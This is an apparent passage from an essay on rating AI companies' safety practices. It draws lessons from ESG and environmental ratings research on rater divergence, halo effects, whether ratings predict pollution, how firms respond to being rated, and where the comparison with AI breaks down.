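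Berg and colleagues did this for every company and every pair of agencies, after sorting 709 indicators into 64 categories. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. (With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.)

The few comparisons available for AI fit this pattern. Giving existential safety half the weight in the AI Safety Index left the top three companies in the same order. But when SaferAI and the index's reviewers applied the same indicators to Google DeepMind's new framework, they reached different verdicts. Agreeing on weights would not remove this measurement divergence, but defining more precisely what earns each score might.

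Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index may do the same. Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, either because Anthropic is better in all of them or because a good reputation in one affects its grades in the others. The institute could use its confidential individual grades to check whether a reviewer who is unusually generous to a company in one domain is also unusually generous to it in others.

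Disagreement among rating agencies also gives companies less reason to improve, because the signals they receive are mixed. Still, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every agency use one standard rating, since that would lock in an imperfect measure and let companies learn to manipulate it.

### Whether environmental ratings predict pollution

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007) tested environmental ratings from the agency KLD against what companies later did. KLD marked companies on seven strengths, such as a strong pollution-prevention programme, and seven concerns, such as recent fines. The researchers matched its ratings of 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003 with government records of toxic emissions, penalties and major spills.

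For penalties and spills, they used ratings from two years earlier. For emissions, they used ratings from the same year, because regulators took two years to publish the figures and KLD couldn't yet have seen them. They compared companies of similar size in the same industry. The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with one more concern, first without accounting for past record and then between companies with the same past record on that outcome.

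| Outcome | One more concern | One more concern, same past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.23 instead of 1.06 | 1.15 instead of 1.06 |
| Chance of a major spill | 16.6% instead of 14.0% | 16.1% instead of 14.0% |

The total number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. This may be partly because the researchers measured only harm, and a strength such as a useful green product might have benefits they didn't measure. But even the strength for pollution prevention had no significant link to later pollution.

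The concerns predicted harm, but past emissions predicted it much better. Industry, year, company size and past emissions together explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 KLD items raised this to 83.2%, while using the KLD items without past emissions gave only 74.5%. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions for their size, KLD had marked only 53% as having substantial emissions. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that KLD should give much more weight to the historical record. They added that simple rules based on objective data almost always beat expert judgement in fields from college admissions to medical diagnosis.

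Most indicators in AI scorecards are what KLD would call strengths. SaferAI rates only written frameworks, and much of the AI Safety Index covers policies, plans and disclosures. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) argues that conventional ESG ratings still don't separate aspirations from performance. It describes how a company might move from aspirations to performance by adopting a workplace safety policy, then setting up a safety team or training programme, and then having fewer accidents. Most AI indicators cover the equivalent of the first two stages.

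A scorecard based on the KLD results would give more weight to what companies have already done, including promises they broke and incidents that outsiders confirmed. Releasing Grok 4 without a model card would then lower xAI's score much more than it could under SaferAI's weights.

### Companies that improved after a bad rating

A rating that predicts little can still do good if it changes what companies do. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, tested this with environmental ratings that guide socially responsible investors. They expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, particularly those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Poorly rated companies did later improve their environmental performance.

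Improvement after a bad rating does not by itself show that the rating worked. Suppose a company normally emits 100 tons a year but emits 120 in the year an agency starts rating it. The next year it will probably be back near 100, even if nobody there has read the rating. A similar unrated company would also fall from 120 to about 100. If the rated company fell to 90, the best estimate of the rating's effect would be 10 tons, not 30.

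The ratings firm KLD covered companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies, until 2001, when it expanded to the S&P 1500 and gave many companies their first ratings. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, Sharkey and Bromley tracked toxic emissions at companies that joined KLD's list between 2001 and 2004 and at companies that stayed off it. They found that companies responded to being rated, whatever rating they received.

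They also examined how companies changed as more of their peers received ratings. If unrated companies clean up because their rivals have been rated, simply comparing rated and unrated companies will understate the ratings' effect. AI raters would face this problem too, since the few companies at the frontier watch one another closely.

The two studies suggest different strategies for rating AI companies. If bad grades cause the improvement, raters should grade strictly and make low grades conspicuous. If companies improve whatever grade they get, raters would achieve more by covering more companies. The transparency index slightly supports the second view, because companies it first rated in 2024 did about as well as those that had already received a poor score.

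Ratings can also have direct financial consequences. KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its share indexes in July 2006 over labour and environmental practices, and the largest American retirement fund then sold more than 50 million of the company's shares, as Chatterji, Levine and Toffel recount. No fund has to sell an AI company's shares because the company gets an F from the Future of Life Institute. The lack of such a penalty may limit how far AI companies respond, but it also gives them less reason to manipulate their grades. With or without a penalty, companies are most likely to make inexpensive changes, and AI companies have mostly offered disclosures.

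### Where the comparison with AI fails

The tests in other fields relied on data that the rated parties did not control. Dranove's team had insurance claims and official death records, and KLD's critics had government records of fines. Companies do report their own toxic emissions, but to a regulator. Most evidence about AI companies comes from the companies, and nobody audits their survey answers. The transparency index is the main exception, because it rates what companies publish, which anyone can look up. Fines under California's SB 53 could eventually provide an outside record of some violations, similar to the one KLD's critics had for pollution.

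The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, so even with perfect data, a correlation between its ratings and an outcome would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant. That is larger than most correlations between a rating and an outcome in any of these fields. With the 924 companies in the ESG study, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough. Adding more years of data would help less than it seems, because Anthropic's ratings and outcomes in 2027 will not be independent of those in 2026.

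Risk adjustment also means something different for AI. It is supposed to remove factors the rated party can't control, such as how ill a surgeon's patients are before surgery or how old a country's population is, but an AI company decides how powerful a model to build. Adjusting for model power would make sense when comparing safeguards, since a company with weak models can avoid disasters without trying, but not when comparing how dangerous the companies are. None of the AI scorecards makes such an adjustment.

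Finally, COVID-19 struck almost every country, so researchers could compare the scores with well over a hundred outcomes. An AI catastrophe would probably start at one company and harm people everywhere, which would give researchers only one data point, about that company. They might also have no chance to publish a better index afterwards.
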